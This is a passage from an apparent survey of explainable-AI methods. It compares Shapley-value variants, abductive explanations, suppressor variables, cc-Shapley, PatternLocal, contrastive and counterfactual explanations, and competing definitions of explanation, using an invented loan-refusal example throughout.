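For the four-feature tree, v(S) becomes 1 only once features 2, 3 and 4 are all known. Whichever of them becomes known last gets the whole point, so on average each gets 1/3, and feature 1 gets 0. With this function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Renumbering the classes doesn't change these scores, but it can change ordinary Shapley values computed by averaging class numbers.

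*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025), a paper mainly about databases, suggests a different way to score features using abductive explanations. A feature's score is the sum of the weights of all the explanations that contain it. In a simple version, one point per explanation is split equally among the features in it.

We can compare these methods on one patient from the medical tree that Huang and Marques-Silva examined. The patient's diagnosis has four abductive explanations: petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) alone; age and neck stiffness; age and vomiting; and age, area of residence, seizures and headache. The last two columns of the table follow from these sets.

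| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | Repaired Shapley value | Equal shares of each explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petechiae | 0.1373 | 0.574 | 1 |
| Age | 0.1172 | 0.257 | 1.25 |
| Neck stiffness | 0.0123 | 0.074 | 0.5 |
| Vomiting | 0.0123 | 0.074 | 0.5 |
| Seizures | 0.0016 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Headache | 0.0016 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Area of residence | 0 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 |
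| Coma | −0.0003 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary Shapley values wrongly indicate that area of residence is irrelevant, but otherwise they rank the relevant features in the same order as the repaired values. Sharing points equally puts age ahead of petechiae, because age belongs to three of the four explanations. So researchers who agree on the abductive explanations can still disagree about which feature matters most.

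The repaired scores also discard information. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the prediction. If the lender's form allowed 13 years in the job, all three features would get 1/3. The applicant would no longer see that missed payments subtracted 20 points and the years in the job added 2.

Bienvenu and colleagues point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), even for very simple types of classifier. Any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features is at least as hard to compute.

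The researchers' tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it also checks the guarantee against only a sample of inputs, which can make a guarantee far too easy to obtain. If nobody else in the sample earned exactly 30 thousand, the applicant's income alone would appear to guarantee the refusal. Grouping similar incomes reduces the problem.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five features that nuSHAP and SHAP ranked highest on 11 datasets. Average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for a network that recognises handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. They report "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too sweeping given the result for irises. Low overlap shows that the tools disagree, but not that people would learn more from nuSHAP. Marques-Silva was still presenting nuSHAP as the successor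 to SHAP in a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

Under the logical definition, the refused applicant's scores of −5, −20 and +2 are not an explanation, even if accurate, because they do not identify which facts were enough for the refusal. "Your income and your three missed payments" is an explanation, as long as the form accepts no more than 12 years. Scores qualify only if someone computes them from sets of sufficient facts, in which case they summarize those sets. The definition does not require the recipient to understand the explanation, so income and the unexplained column V17 could form a valid abductive explanation for an applicant who does not know what V17 means.

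## Relevance to the model and relevance to the outcome

The logical definition, like the ones before it, concerns only the model. But an applicant who reads "missed payments: −20" may take it to mean that borrowers who miss payments are less likely to repay. "This feature is relevant" can therefore mean either that the model's output depends on the feature or that the feature carries information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict, such as whether the applicant would repay.

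Neither kind of relevance implies the other. A lender's model might not use savings even if savings predict repayment well. Conversely, the most accurate possible model may depend heavily on a feature that by itself carries no information about the outcome.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a very simple example. Y is the quantity to predict, X2 is statistically independent of Y, and the other available feature is

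X1 = Y − X2

The best model adds the two features, because X1 + X2 = Y. If Y is 3 and X2 is 2, then X1 is 1 and the model correctly outputs 3. If both features are zero on average, Shapley values in their usual form credit X1 with 1 and X2 with 2, as does gradient times input. X2 gets two thirds of the credit, although knowing X2 alone does not help predict Y.

X2 improves the prediction by cancelling the noise in X1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

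Haufe and colleagues point out that a change in X2 in the real world would not affect the model's output. If X2 rises from 2 to 4, X1 falls from 1 to −1, so their sum, which is the model's output, is still 3. But if someone edits only the entry for X2 and leaves X1 at 1, the output rises to 5. Shapley values credit X2 because they rely on such edits. Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

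The noise doesn't have to cancel perfectly. In another of their examples, the outcome is +1 or −1 and shifts X1 but not X2, and the two features contain correlated noise. For every unit of weight on X1, the best linear model gives X2 a weight of −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in X1 and X2. If the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, X2's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than X1's.

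Age can be a suppressor in medicine. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the model's score is the patient's measured pressure minus that normal value. The average patient is 50, so their normal pressure is 125.

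| Patient | Reading | Normal for age | Score | Contribution of pressure | Contribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 | 150 | 135 | 15 | +25 | −10 |
| Aged 30 | 130 | 115 | 15 | +5 | +10 |

Both patients have the same score. Age is unrelated to the disease and matters only for interpreting the reading. The contributions are correct, but a doctor could easily conclude from them, wrongly, that old age protects against the disease and youth promotes it.

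### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want to know when a high score allows a conclusion about the outcome. They use a criterion called the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if

feature j gets a score that indicates importance ⇒ feature j is statistically associated with the outcome

The property requires only that any feature with a nonzero score be informative. A method can satisfy it while giving an informative feature a score of zero, and a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it trivially. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient for the uses they discuss.

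Haufe and colleagues argue in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that the main uses of relevance scores all presuppose this property, and that common methods lack it.

One use of feature-relevance explanations is checking a model. A radiologist may trust a diagnosis if the highlighted tissue looks cancerous and reject the model if the highlighted area has no known connection to cancer. But the highlighted area might be a suppressor, in which case the radiologist would be rejecting a good model. Similarly, if an applicant's sex gets a high relevance score in a hiring model, the model may be using a connection between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature.

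Another use is scientific discovery. Researchers hope to find unknown combinations of genes behind a disease by looking at the features a successful model relies on. If some of these features are suppressors, the researchers may investigate genes that are unrelated to the disease.

People also use explanations to decide what to change. For this use, a feature has to cause the outcome, not just be statistically associated with it. Relieving a symptom, for example, may lower a model's estimate that a patient has a disease without treating the disease. Sarpong and Commey say that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that these associations are causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

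Haufe and colleagues report that, for linear models, the scores of gradient-based methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights. These methods therefore credit any suppressor that has a nonzero weight. Haufe and colleagues also list LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP as methods that credit suppressors, but add that the result for Shapley values may depend on the characteristic function.

Using a readable model, as Rudin recommends, does not avoid the problem. Even a formula as simple as X1 + X2 does not show whether X2 is a second piece of evidence or a correction to X1, because that depends on how the features are related in the data.

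Faithfulness tests do not expose the problem either, because a method does better on them when it gives suppressors high scores. In the example, if pixel-flipping replaces X2 with its average of zero, the prediction drops from 3 to 1 and is wrong by 2, so a method that gave X2 a high score would pass.

### Whether an explanation should leave suppressors out

One reply is that a faithful explanation has to include X2 because the model adds it. If a clinic enters a patient's age as 30 instead of 70 in the blood-pressure example, the score rises from 15 to 35. An explanation that gave age zero relevance would hide the source of the error.

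Many researchers think only the model needs explaining. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a page from a British research hub for healthcare AI, states that explainable AI "explains the model, not the world". Slides from the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, quote Rudin making the same point but contrast this with Lipton's remark that the real goal may be to explore the structure of the data.

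Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs may need that information. They object, rightly, to the further conclusions that people draw. Although the score of 2 for X2 is not an error, it is a mistake to infer from it that X2 predicts Y.

Sometimes the missing information is easy to get. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example, a simple count of the training data showed that the word "Posting" was a misleading clue and not a suppressor. The researchers knew to check that word because the relevance scores had highlighted it.

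### Interventional and observational Shapley values

The distinction between model and outcome also lies behind a long dispute about Shapley values. There are two common choices of characteristic function:

- **Interventional:** take every case in the data, overwrite the known features with the values from the input being explained, and average the model's outputs.
- **Observational:** take only the cases that already have those values for the known features, and average the model's outputs.

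The results are the same if the features are independent. If they are correlated, the observational average also reflects what the known features reveal about the unknown ones.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, both features are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, so the average output is 0.5. For the input (1, 1), the observational approach gives x₂ a score of 0.25, although the model does not use it. If x₁ is not yet known, learning that x₂ is 1 implies that x₁ is also 1, which raises the expected output by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. If x₁ is already known, x₂ adds nothing. The score is the average of these two contributions, 0.5 and 0. The interventional approach gives x₂ a score of zero because overwriting x₂ never affects the output.

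Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional approach because a model's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related. Finding out what one input does therefore requires setting it without changing the others. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with observational averages but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition, and they warn other researchers against "improving" it.

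Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so interventional values gave it no credit, but observational values did because it is correlated with the inputs. Observational values can therefore help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers left out.

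Chen and colleagues then compared the two approaches on loans and on genes. For the loans, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, as they more or less acknowledge. In a linear model such as the invented lender's, the interventional value of a feature is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average. The test also measures only the predicted risk, not whether the applicants would repay.

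Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones because they also assigned relevance to genes that the model had dropped. A biologist looking for candidates to test in the laboratory would prefer the observational ranking.

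"True to the data" is a somewhat misleading label, however, because observational values can still credit suppressors. In the example where Y is 3, assume that Y and X2 are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variances. Learning X2 alone leaves the expected output at 0. Learning that X1 is 1 raises it to 0.5, and then learning X2 raises it to 3. X2 therefore gets the average of 0 and 2.5, which is 1.25.

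| Case | Feature | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores x₂, which always equals x₁ | x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| | x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model adds X1 and the suppressor X2 | X1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| | X2 | 2 | 1.25 |

Observational values give credit to a feature that the model ignores in the first case and to one that is independent of the outcome in the second, so they do not reliably indicate a feature's relevance to either the model or the outcome.

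### The cost of each choice

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice a catch-22. Computing observational values requires estimating how the features depend on one another for every possible set of known features. With d features there are 2ᵈ such sets, so in practice the estimates have to come from further modelling, which can introduce its own errors.

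The scores also depend on which features the analyst includes. In Janzing and colleagues' example, adding a third feature that always equals the other two would reduce each score from 0.25 to about 0.17, although the model and its output would stay the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a sensitive feature has a harmless-looking duplicate, two auditors of the same model can report different amounts of influence for the sensitive feature, depending on whether they count the duplicate separately.

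Interventional values avoid these problems but rely on inputs that may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Overwriting the first two while drawing the third from other cases will almost always break this rule. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be meaningless, but they still affect the scores.

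A dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic inputs that SHAP generates. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which researchers built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones, so that the explanations look fair.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, nevertheless sides with Janzing and colleagues. He shows that observational values amount to treating every correlation between two features as causation in both directions at once and averaging the results. He considers this unsound in principle, but he sees impossible inputs, such as a 15-year-old with a driving licence, as a practical problem that better data or better-behaved models can at least partly solve.

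This is convincing for the refused applicant, who wants to know what the lender's model did. If the model ignores age, an explanation that counts age as relevant because older people tend to have been in their jobs longer would misdescribe the model. But impossible inputs are more than a practical problem when the lender both builds the model and supplies the explanation.

### Filtering suppressors out of the scores

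Several recent methods try to produce scores that say something about the outcome. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose one called PatternLocal. It begins with the weighted sum that LIME or a similar tool fits to the model around one input. It then reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the output from the features, it measures how strongly each feature varies with the output of the weighted sum, using training examples near the input:

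score of feature j = Cov(x_j, ỹ) / Var(ỹ)

Here ỹ is the output of the weighted sum, Cov is the covariance and Var is the variance. In the example X1 = Y − X2, the sum X1 + X2 equals Y. X2 does not vary with Y, so its score is 0, and the score of X1 is 1.

Gjølbye and colleagues use the output of the weighted sum rather than the true outcome, because using the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model. PatternLocal is therefore a compromise. It searches for features that vary with the model's output in real data. These features are informative about the outcome only to the extent that the model is accurate.

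The tests of PatternLocal used 40,000 synthetic images in which small geometric shapes determined the class. In some versions, the background noise was smoothed so that pixels outside a shape could help a model cancel the noise inside it. The tests compared 11 methods, including simple edge detectors, by how closely their scores matched the known location of the shapes. PatternLocal clearly did best when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate in smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. The edge detectors, which don't use the model, did well because the shapes had sharp outlines. They failed in example images from a second test on 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, where PatternLocal matched the lesions more closely than LIME did.

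The comparison gave every method favourable conditions, because the researchers tuned the settings against the correct answers, which someone explaining a real model does not have. PatternLocal also requires training data similar to the input, and it works best when the same position means the same thing in every image, as in standardised medical scans.

### Conspicuous features

The success of the edge detectors raises the possibility that heatmaps often highlight whatever stands out in an image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They created three training sets:

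- **Informative watermark:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- **Uninformative watermark:** half of each class had it.
- **No watermark.**

Models trained with the informative watermark relied on it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar test images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Models trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on all the test sets.

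Clark and colleagues measured the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area relative to the whole image, using five methods that included integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. For all three training sets, this ratio was around 2 when a test image had the watermark and around 1 when it did not. If relevance scores reflected informativeness, the ratio should have been much higher in the first group of models. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3%.

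The watermark received the highest relevance scores in the models trained without watermarks. Those scores may still be correct about the models, since an unfamiliar object can disturb a prediction. The models' performance fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had the watermark, so it did affect their outputs. The experiment shows that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a model learned a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the watermark had no effect on the output.

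The result of a further test is harder to reconcile with either kind of relevance. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour coding, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the models were about as accurate as before. But with SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area instead of raising it. The reference input may be part of the reason, because an input of all zeros is a black image in one coding and a white one in the other.

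In a second study with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, brightening an image raised the importance of its lightness values for four of the five methods, whether or not lightness had been informative in training. Clark and colleagues conclude that relevance scores depend mainly on salience, not informativeness, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes.

They tested one standard type of network with default settings, so the conclusion may not hold for other networks. Still, it weakens the example of the horse pictures with a copyright tag, where a heatmap seemed to reveal what a model had learned. A single heatmap that highlights the tag would be weak evidence that the model relied on it. The tutorial's comparison of two models on the same photograph is stronger evidence, because the tag was equally conspicuous in both cases but only one heatmap highlighted it.

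### Testing features one at a time

There is a simple way to guarantee the statistical association property: score each feature by how much it reveals about the outcome on its own. Suppressors then get zero. But Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object that this misses features that matter only in combination. Their example is an outcome that is the product of two independent features, Y = X1 × X2. The example works if each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Y is then zero on average whether one knows X1, X2 or neither, although the two together determine it completely. (With the values 0 and 1, which the paper uses, each feature would reveal something on its own: learning that X1 is 1 raises the average of Y from 1/4 to 1/2.)

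The example is also a problem for the statistical association property, under which neither feature should get credit because neither is associated with Y on its own. PatternLocal violates the property in a similar case. In an example from Gjølbye and colleagues, the class depends on two features jointly, and a third feature is a suppressor. PatternLocal correctly gives the suppressor zero, but it credits the other two features even though each is independent of the class on its own.

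One might relax the property to allow features that are informative in combination with others. That would readmit suppressors, because X2 in the original example is informative about Y once X1 is known. No purely statistical criterion can separate the two cases, as a pair of invented examples shows:

- **A staircase light:** people flip two switches, X1 and X2, at random, and the light is on when they match. With +1 for "up" and "on", Y = X1 × X2.
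- **A coded message:** Y is a secret yes or no, X2 is a random key, and the sender transmits X1 = Y × X2.

Both examples produce the same four combinations of values, equally often, so a model trained on either would learn to multiply X1 by X2. But both switches affect the light, while the key has no connection to the secret and only decodes the message. Telling the two examples apart requires knowing which variables cause which.

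Martin and Haufe build this knowledge into the Shapley value. Their main example is a blood test for diabetes. A patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast, and the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for a diabetic patient and 0 otherwise. Suppose G is 125. If C is 0, diabetes is almost certain, because nothing else explains the high reading. If C is 100, breakfast explains it and diabetes is very unlikely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look like protection against diabetes.

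The problem arises from treating glucose as an observation when scoring breakfast. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both raise glucose, so among people with the same glucose reading, those who ate less are more likely to be diabetic. Causal-context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, instead measure what a feature reveals about the outcome when the other features are set by intervention. If someone fixed the glucose level artificially, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes, and breakfast gets a score of zero. Its usefulness in interpreting the glucose reading counts towards glucose's score instead.

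When X1 and X2 are both +1 in the invented examples, the formula gives each switch a score of 0.5. In the coded message, it gives X1 0.5 and the key 0, so the scores no longer add up to 1, the difference between the outcome and its average. Crediting only the right features can therefore mean giving up completeness.

Martin and Haufe also simulated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and examined how accounting for one feature changed the importance of another. cc-Shapley largely removed the misleading associations that ordinary Shapley values created, like the one in the breakfast example. In a second simulated diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed this. On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley preserved a slight positive association that ordinary values had blurred or reversed.

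cc-Shapley needs a correct diagram of which variables cause which, with no hidden common causes, and such diagrams are rarely available. The computation required also grows quickly as features are added, and the method doesn't suit images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning. Its scores relate to the outcome Y, not to the output of a particular model. A lender could compute them from repayment records without having a model, so they cannot explain why a model refused someone.

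### The verdict on each claim

A list of scored features can support the claim that the model's output depends on those features if the method gives no credit to inputs the model ignores and impossible inputs do not distort the scores. Suppressors belong on such a list because the model's output depends on them. The refused applicant's list meets both conditions because the lender's formula is linear and −20 is exactly the difference between three missed payments and one.

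Even when relevance scores describe a model accurately, they are not by themselves evidence that its features carry information about the outcome. The −20 for missed payments would be the same if the lender had guessed the weight. The lender would need repayment records to show that missed payments predict default, and causal evidence to show that avoiding them would make the applicant more likely to repay.

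## Explanation as an answer to someone's why-question

Some researchers count something as an explanation only if it answers a question that somebody has, such as the refused applicant's "Why did you refuse my loan?" None of the definitions discussed so far requires anyone to have asked for an explanation.

Miller (2018) is the best-known advocate of this view in AI research. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, he defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He reports four findings about the answers people give and expect.

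### What people expect from an explanation

People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. People often leave the foil unstated. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

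People also rarely give or expect every cause of an event, and they tend to pick the abnormal ones. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 partly because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, but people prefer to cite its faulty seals, since oxygen is present at every launch. Relevance scores are similarly selective if the reference is the average applicant, because a feature that all applicants share then gets a score of zero. If the reference is all zeros, such a feature could get the largest score.

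The third finding is that people care more about causes than probabilities. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Similarly, "People with your record often default" would probably not satisfy the refused applicant. This criticism applies less to relevance scores, at least for the lender's formula, where changing an entry on the form changes the score. In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) deny that LIME and SHAP support causal interpretations in general, because both methods query the model on unrealistic inputs and rely on approximations.

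Finally, explanations are social. People give them in conversation and adapt them to what the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly already knew about either George or the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to cite whatever they thought the other person didn't know.

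This finding is harder to turn into a rule for lenders. Palacio and colleagues point out that giving different explanations for two identical cases may be unfair. A lender can avoid this by giving both applicants the same facts and letting them ask further questions.

### Attributing a cause and explaining it to someone

The psychologist Denis Hilton distinguishes two stages. First, someone works out what caused an event, which psychologists call attribution. Then they convey the cause to another person to close a gap in that person's knowledge. Only the second stage is explaining, because an explanation is always given to someone. Hilton adds that explainers should follow the ordinary rules of cooperative conversation by saying what they believe to be true, saying no more than necessary, keeping to what is relevant and being clear.

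The philosopher David Lewis also thought of explaining an event as one person trying to convey information about its causal history to another.

Miller applies Hilton's distinction to AI. Extracting and displaying the causes of a decision is attribution, which is often the easiest part of the work because the causes are available inside the model. The recipient may be able to build an explanation from these causes but has not been given one. On this view, the applicant's scores of −5, −20 and +2 are attributions from which an explanation might be built.

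The distinction is useful, but it does not show that relevance scores are the wrong basis for an explanation. A loan officer who tells an applicant "Mainly because of your three missed payments" is explaining a decision to someone, and may well have taken the reason from a list of relevance scores.

### The missing alternative

The first finding leads to a more specific objection to relevance scores. If every why-question has the form "Why this and not that?", an answer has to concern the difference between the two. A heatmap of the pixels that counted towards "boat" does not answer the question, because it does not show whether the alternative was "car", "lighthouse" or no boat at all.

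Miller uses a program that classifies arthropods to show why the foil matters. The number of eyes can explain why the program labelled a picture "fly" and not "beetle", since in Miller's simplified scheme flies have five and beetles have two. Both have six legs, so the number of legs cannot explain that choice, but it is a good answer if the foil is "spider", because spiders have eight.

The same thing happens with the refused applicant, who earns 30 thousand, has missed three payments and has six years in the job. Suppose the lender accepted this applicant last year, with the same income but only one missed payment and five years in the job. Suppose it also accepted a neighbour who has the applicant's record but earns 60 thousand.

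| The applicant's question | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did I score lower than the average applicant? | −5 | −20 | +2 | −23 |
| Why did you refuse me now, when you accepted me last year? | 0 | −20 | +2 | −18 |
| Why did you refuse me, when you accepted my neighbour? | −15 | 0 | 0 | −15 |

Missed payments are the main reason in the first two rows but not a reason in the third. The usual list of relevance scores does answer a contrastive question, with the average applicant as the alternative. But readers can't tell this from the list, and they may have a different question.

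The applicant most likely wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of granting it. The lender would have granted it if the applicant had missed two fewer payments or earned 26 thousand more, but the applicant cannot work out either fact from the three scores alone. They would also need to know the pass mark, the average applicant's details and that the formula only adds its terms. They could then work out that they were 13 points short and that each extra thousand of income is worth half a point.

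### Questions, alternatives and kinds of relevance

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen worked out the structure of why-questions in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a why-question in his account has three parts: the fact to be explained, a set of alternatives, and a relevance relation, meaning the kind of connection the questioner wants between the answer and the fact. The answer must be true and favour the fact over the alternatives.

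The relevance relation helps clarify the debate about scores, because people asking about the same refusal may want different connections explained. One person may want to know how many points each feature took away, and another may want a set of facts that guaranteed the refusal. Shapley values can be a correct answer to the first question, and abductive explanations to the second.

Van Fraassen does not limit what can serve as a relevance relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that one could therefore define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules out such a relation, although his account then relies mostly on background knowledge to exclude bad explanations. The problem is easier to solve for a trained model. If changing an applicant's star sign never changes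 the lender's score, the sign has no influence on the refusal, whatever the applicant believes about astrology.

### Relevance relative to a named alternative

Researchers who develop relevance scores have a reply to the contrast objection. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, agree that explanations are relative, and distinguish explaining a prediction as it stands from explaining it relative to an alternative, as in "why is this image classified as car and not as truck". They say that methods such as LRP can give both kinds of explanation.

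One way to do this is to explain the difference between two class scores. Suppose a network scores a picture 8 for "car" and 4 for "truck", with each score made up as follows.

| Feature | Points for "car" | Points for "truck" | "Car" minus "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Headlights | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low roof | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary heatmap for "car" would highlight the wheels, while the contrastive one would highlight only the roof, which is also what a person would mention. The objection therefore applies to how people usually present relevance scores and does not rule out the scores themselves.

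The explainer still has to find out which alternative the recipient has in mind, either by asking or by guessing that the recipient is comparing the case with a normal one. For example, Miller suggests explaining a glaucoma diagnosis by comparing the patient with typical people who do not have the disease.

A simpler option is to use the event not happening as the alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does this for a program that schedules hospital nurses. When a user questions one of the program's choices, the system works out what would have gone wrong otherwise. For example, a shift with one nurse instead of the required three incurs a penalty of 7 points. But an event can fail to happen in many different ways, and the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that explaining why it happened rather than not happening means giving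 all its causes. This hardly matters for a loan, because the only alternative to refusal is acceptance.

Naming the alternative does not show the applicant what would have led to it. The scores can divide up the 13 missing points in more than one way, as the comparisons with different people at the pass mark showed.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned one output because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and says it would have offered one at £45,000. A contrastive explanation in the logical sense names only the features to change,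 whereas a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values.

The idea fits the interventionist theory of causation, associated with James Woodward, in which a cause is something one could change to change its effect. However, Wachter and colleagues claim nothing about causes in the outside world. They note that a person might trust somebody for being a Capricorn. It would then be true that this person would not have trusted a Leo, although star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

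Ideally, the change should be as small as possible, but "small" depends on how one measures distance. The refused applicant could reach the pass mark in several ways:

- two fewer missed payments
- 26 thousand more income
- one fewer missed payment and 6 thousand more income

More time in the job would not be enough by itself, because the form allows at most 12 years. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals instead of only the closest one, and choosing them partly by what the person can change.

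They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and one counterfactual may not serve all three aims. The first item on the list is poor advice because the applicant cannot undo missed payments, but it would be very useful to an applicant who can prove that two of the three were recorded by mistake.

Counterfactuals can also be misleading as advice because they assume that everything else stays the same. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays 56 thousand, exactly 26 thousand more than before. Their years in the job fall to zero, so the new score is 28 − 30 + 0 = −2, and the lender refuses again. To avoid this kind of problem, Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income and career together.

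*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) compares counterfactuals with SHAP on data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. SHAP gave the amount requested the highest score for all four refused loans, which the paper considers insufficient to explain any of the refusals. For one of the loans, the paper lists all the counterfactual explanations and marks which features were too large or too small for acceptance. This comparison judges SHAP on whether it shows what would have to change for a loan to be accepted. SHAP isn't designed to show that, but it is probably what most borrowers want to know.

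Counterfactuals leave out information too. The applicant can't learn from those listed above that their years in the job helped, or that missed payments lowered their score by four times as many points as income did, relative to the average applicant. A lender that gives only one counterfactual also chooses what to reveal, and could mention income but not the missed payments.

### Definitions that require understanding

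Some definitions also require that an explanation help someone understand. Palacio and colleagues define an explanation as the process of describing facts in a way that helps a human understand something related to them. If only another machine uses the description, they call it verification. They define interpretation as assigning a meaning to the description, for example by agreeing that red pixels have high relevance. Montavon, Samek and Müller instead put interpretation before explanation, because it supplies the readable domain from which an explanation selects features.

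*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines several earlier definitions into a similar one, in which an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of something, in a given context and for a given goal. That someone represents a target group, such as consumers or maintenance workers, so an explanation that suits typical customers still counts even if it confuses one of them. The standard for understanding is also fairly low, since a person needs only one or several related abilities, such as making sense of how the information is presented.

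The paper ends with a stricter definition, which requires the information to be "provably correct" and to contribute "measurably" to understanding. These requirements are meant to exclude explanations based on false information, but the paper concedes that an explanation can lack these qualities. The final version therefore seems to define a good explanation more than explanation in general.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, separates the explainer's work from the recipient's. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an event understandable. The recipient then has to interpret the account, and whether they succeed is an empirical question. SHAP scores can be mathematically sound and still not make the event understandable to a recipient who doesn't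 know what the features mean.

### Accounts that are correct but incomprehensible, or satisfying but false

These definitions differ in how they treat a correct account that nobody understands and a false account that satisfies the person who asked. The answers below are inferences from the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Correct, but nobody understands it | Satisfying, but false |
|---|---|---|
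| Montavon, Samek and Müller | Explanation, if the domain is readable | Not an explanation |
| Lewis | Explanation, if someone tried to convey it | Not an explanation |
| Van Fraassen | Explanation, if it answers the question | Not an explanation |
| Palacio and colleagues | Not an explanation | Not an explanation |
| Leue and colleagues, first version | Not an explanation | Unclear |
| Leue and colleagues, final version | Not an explanation | Not an explanation |
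| Zhong | Explanation, but hard to interpret | Possibly an explanation, but an unfaithful one |

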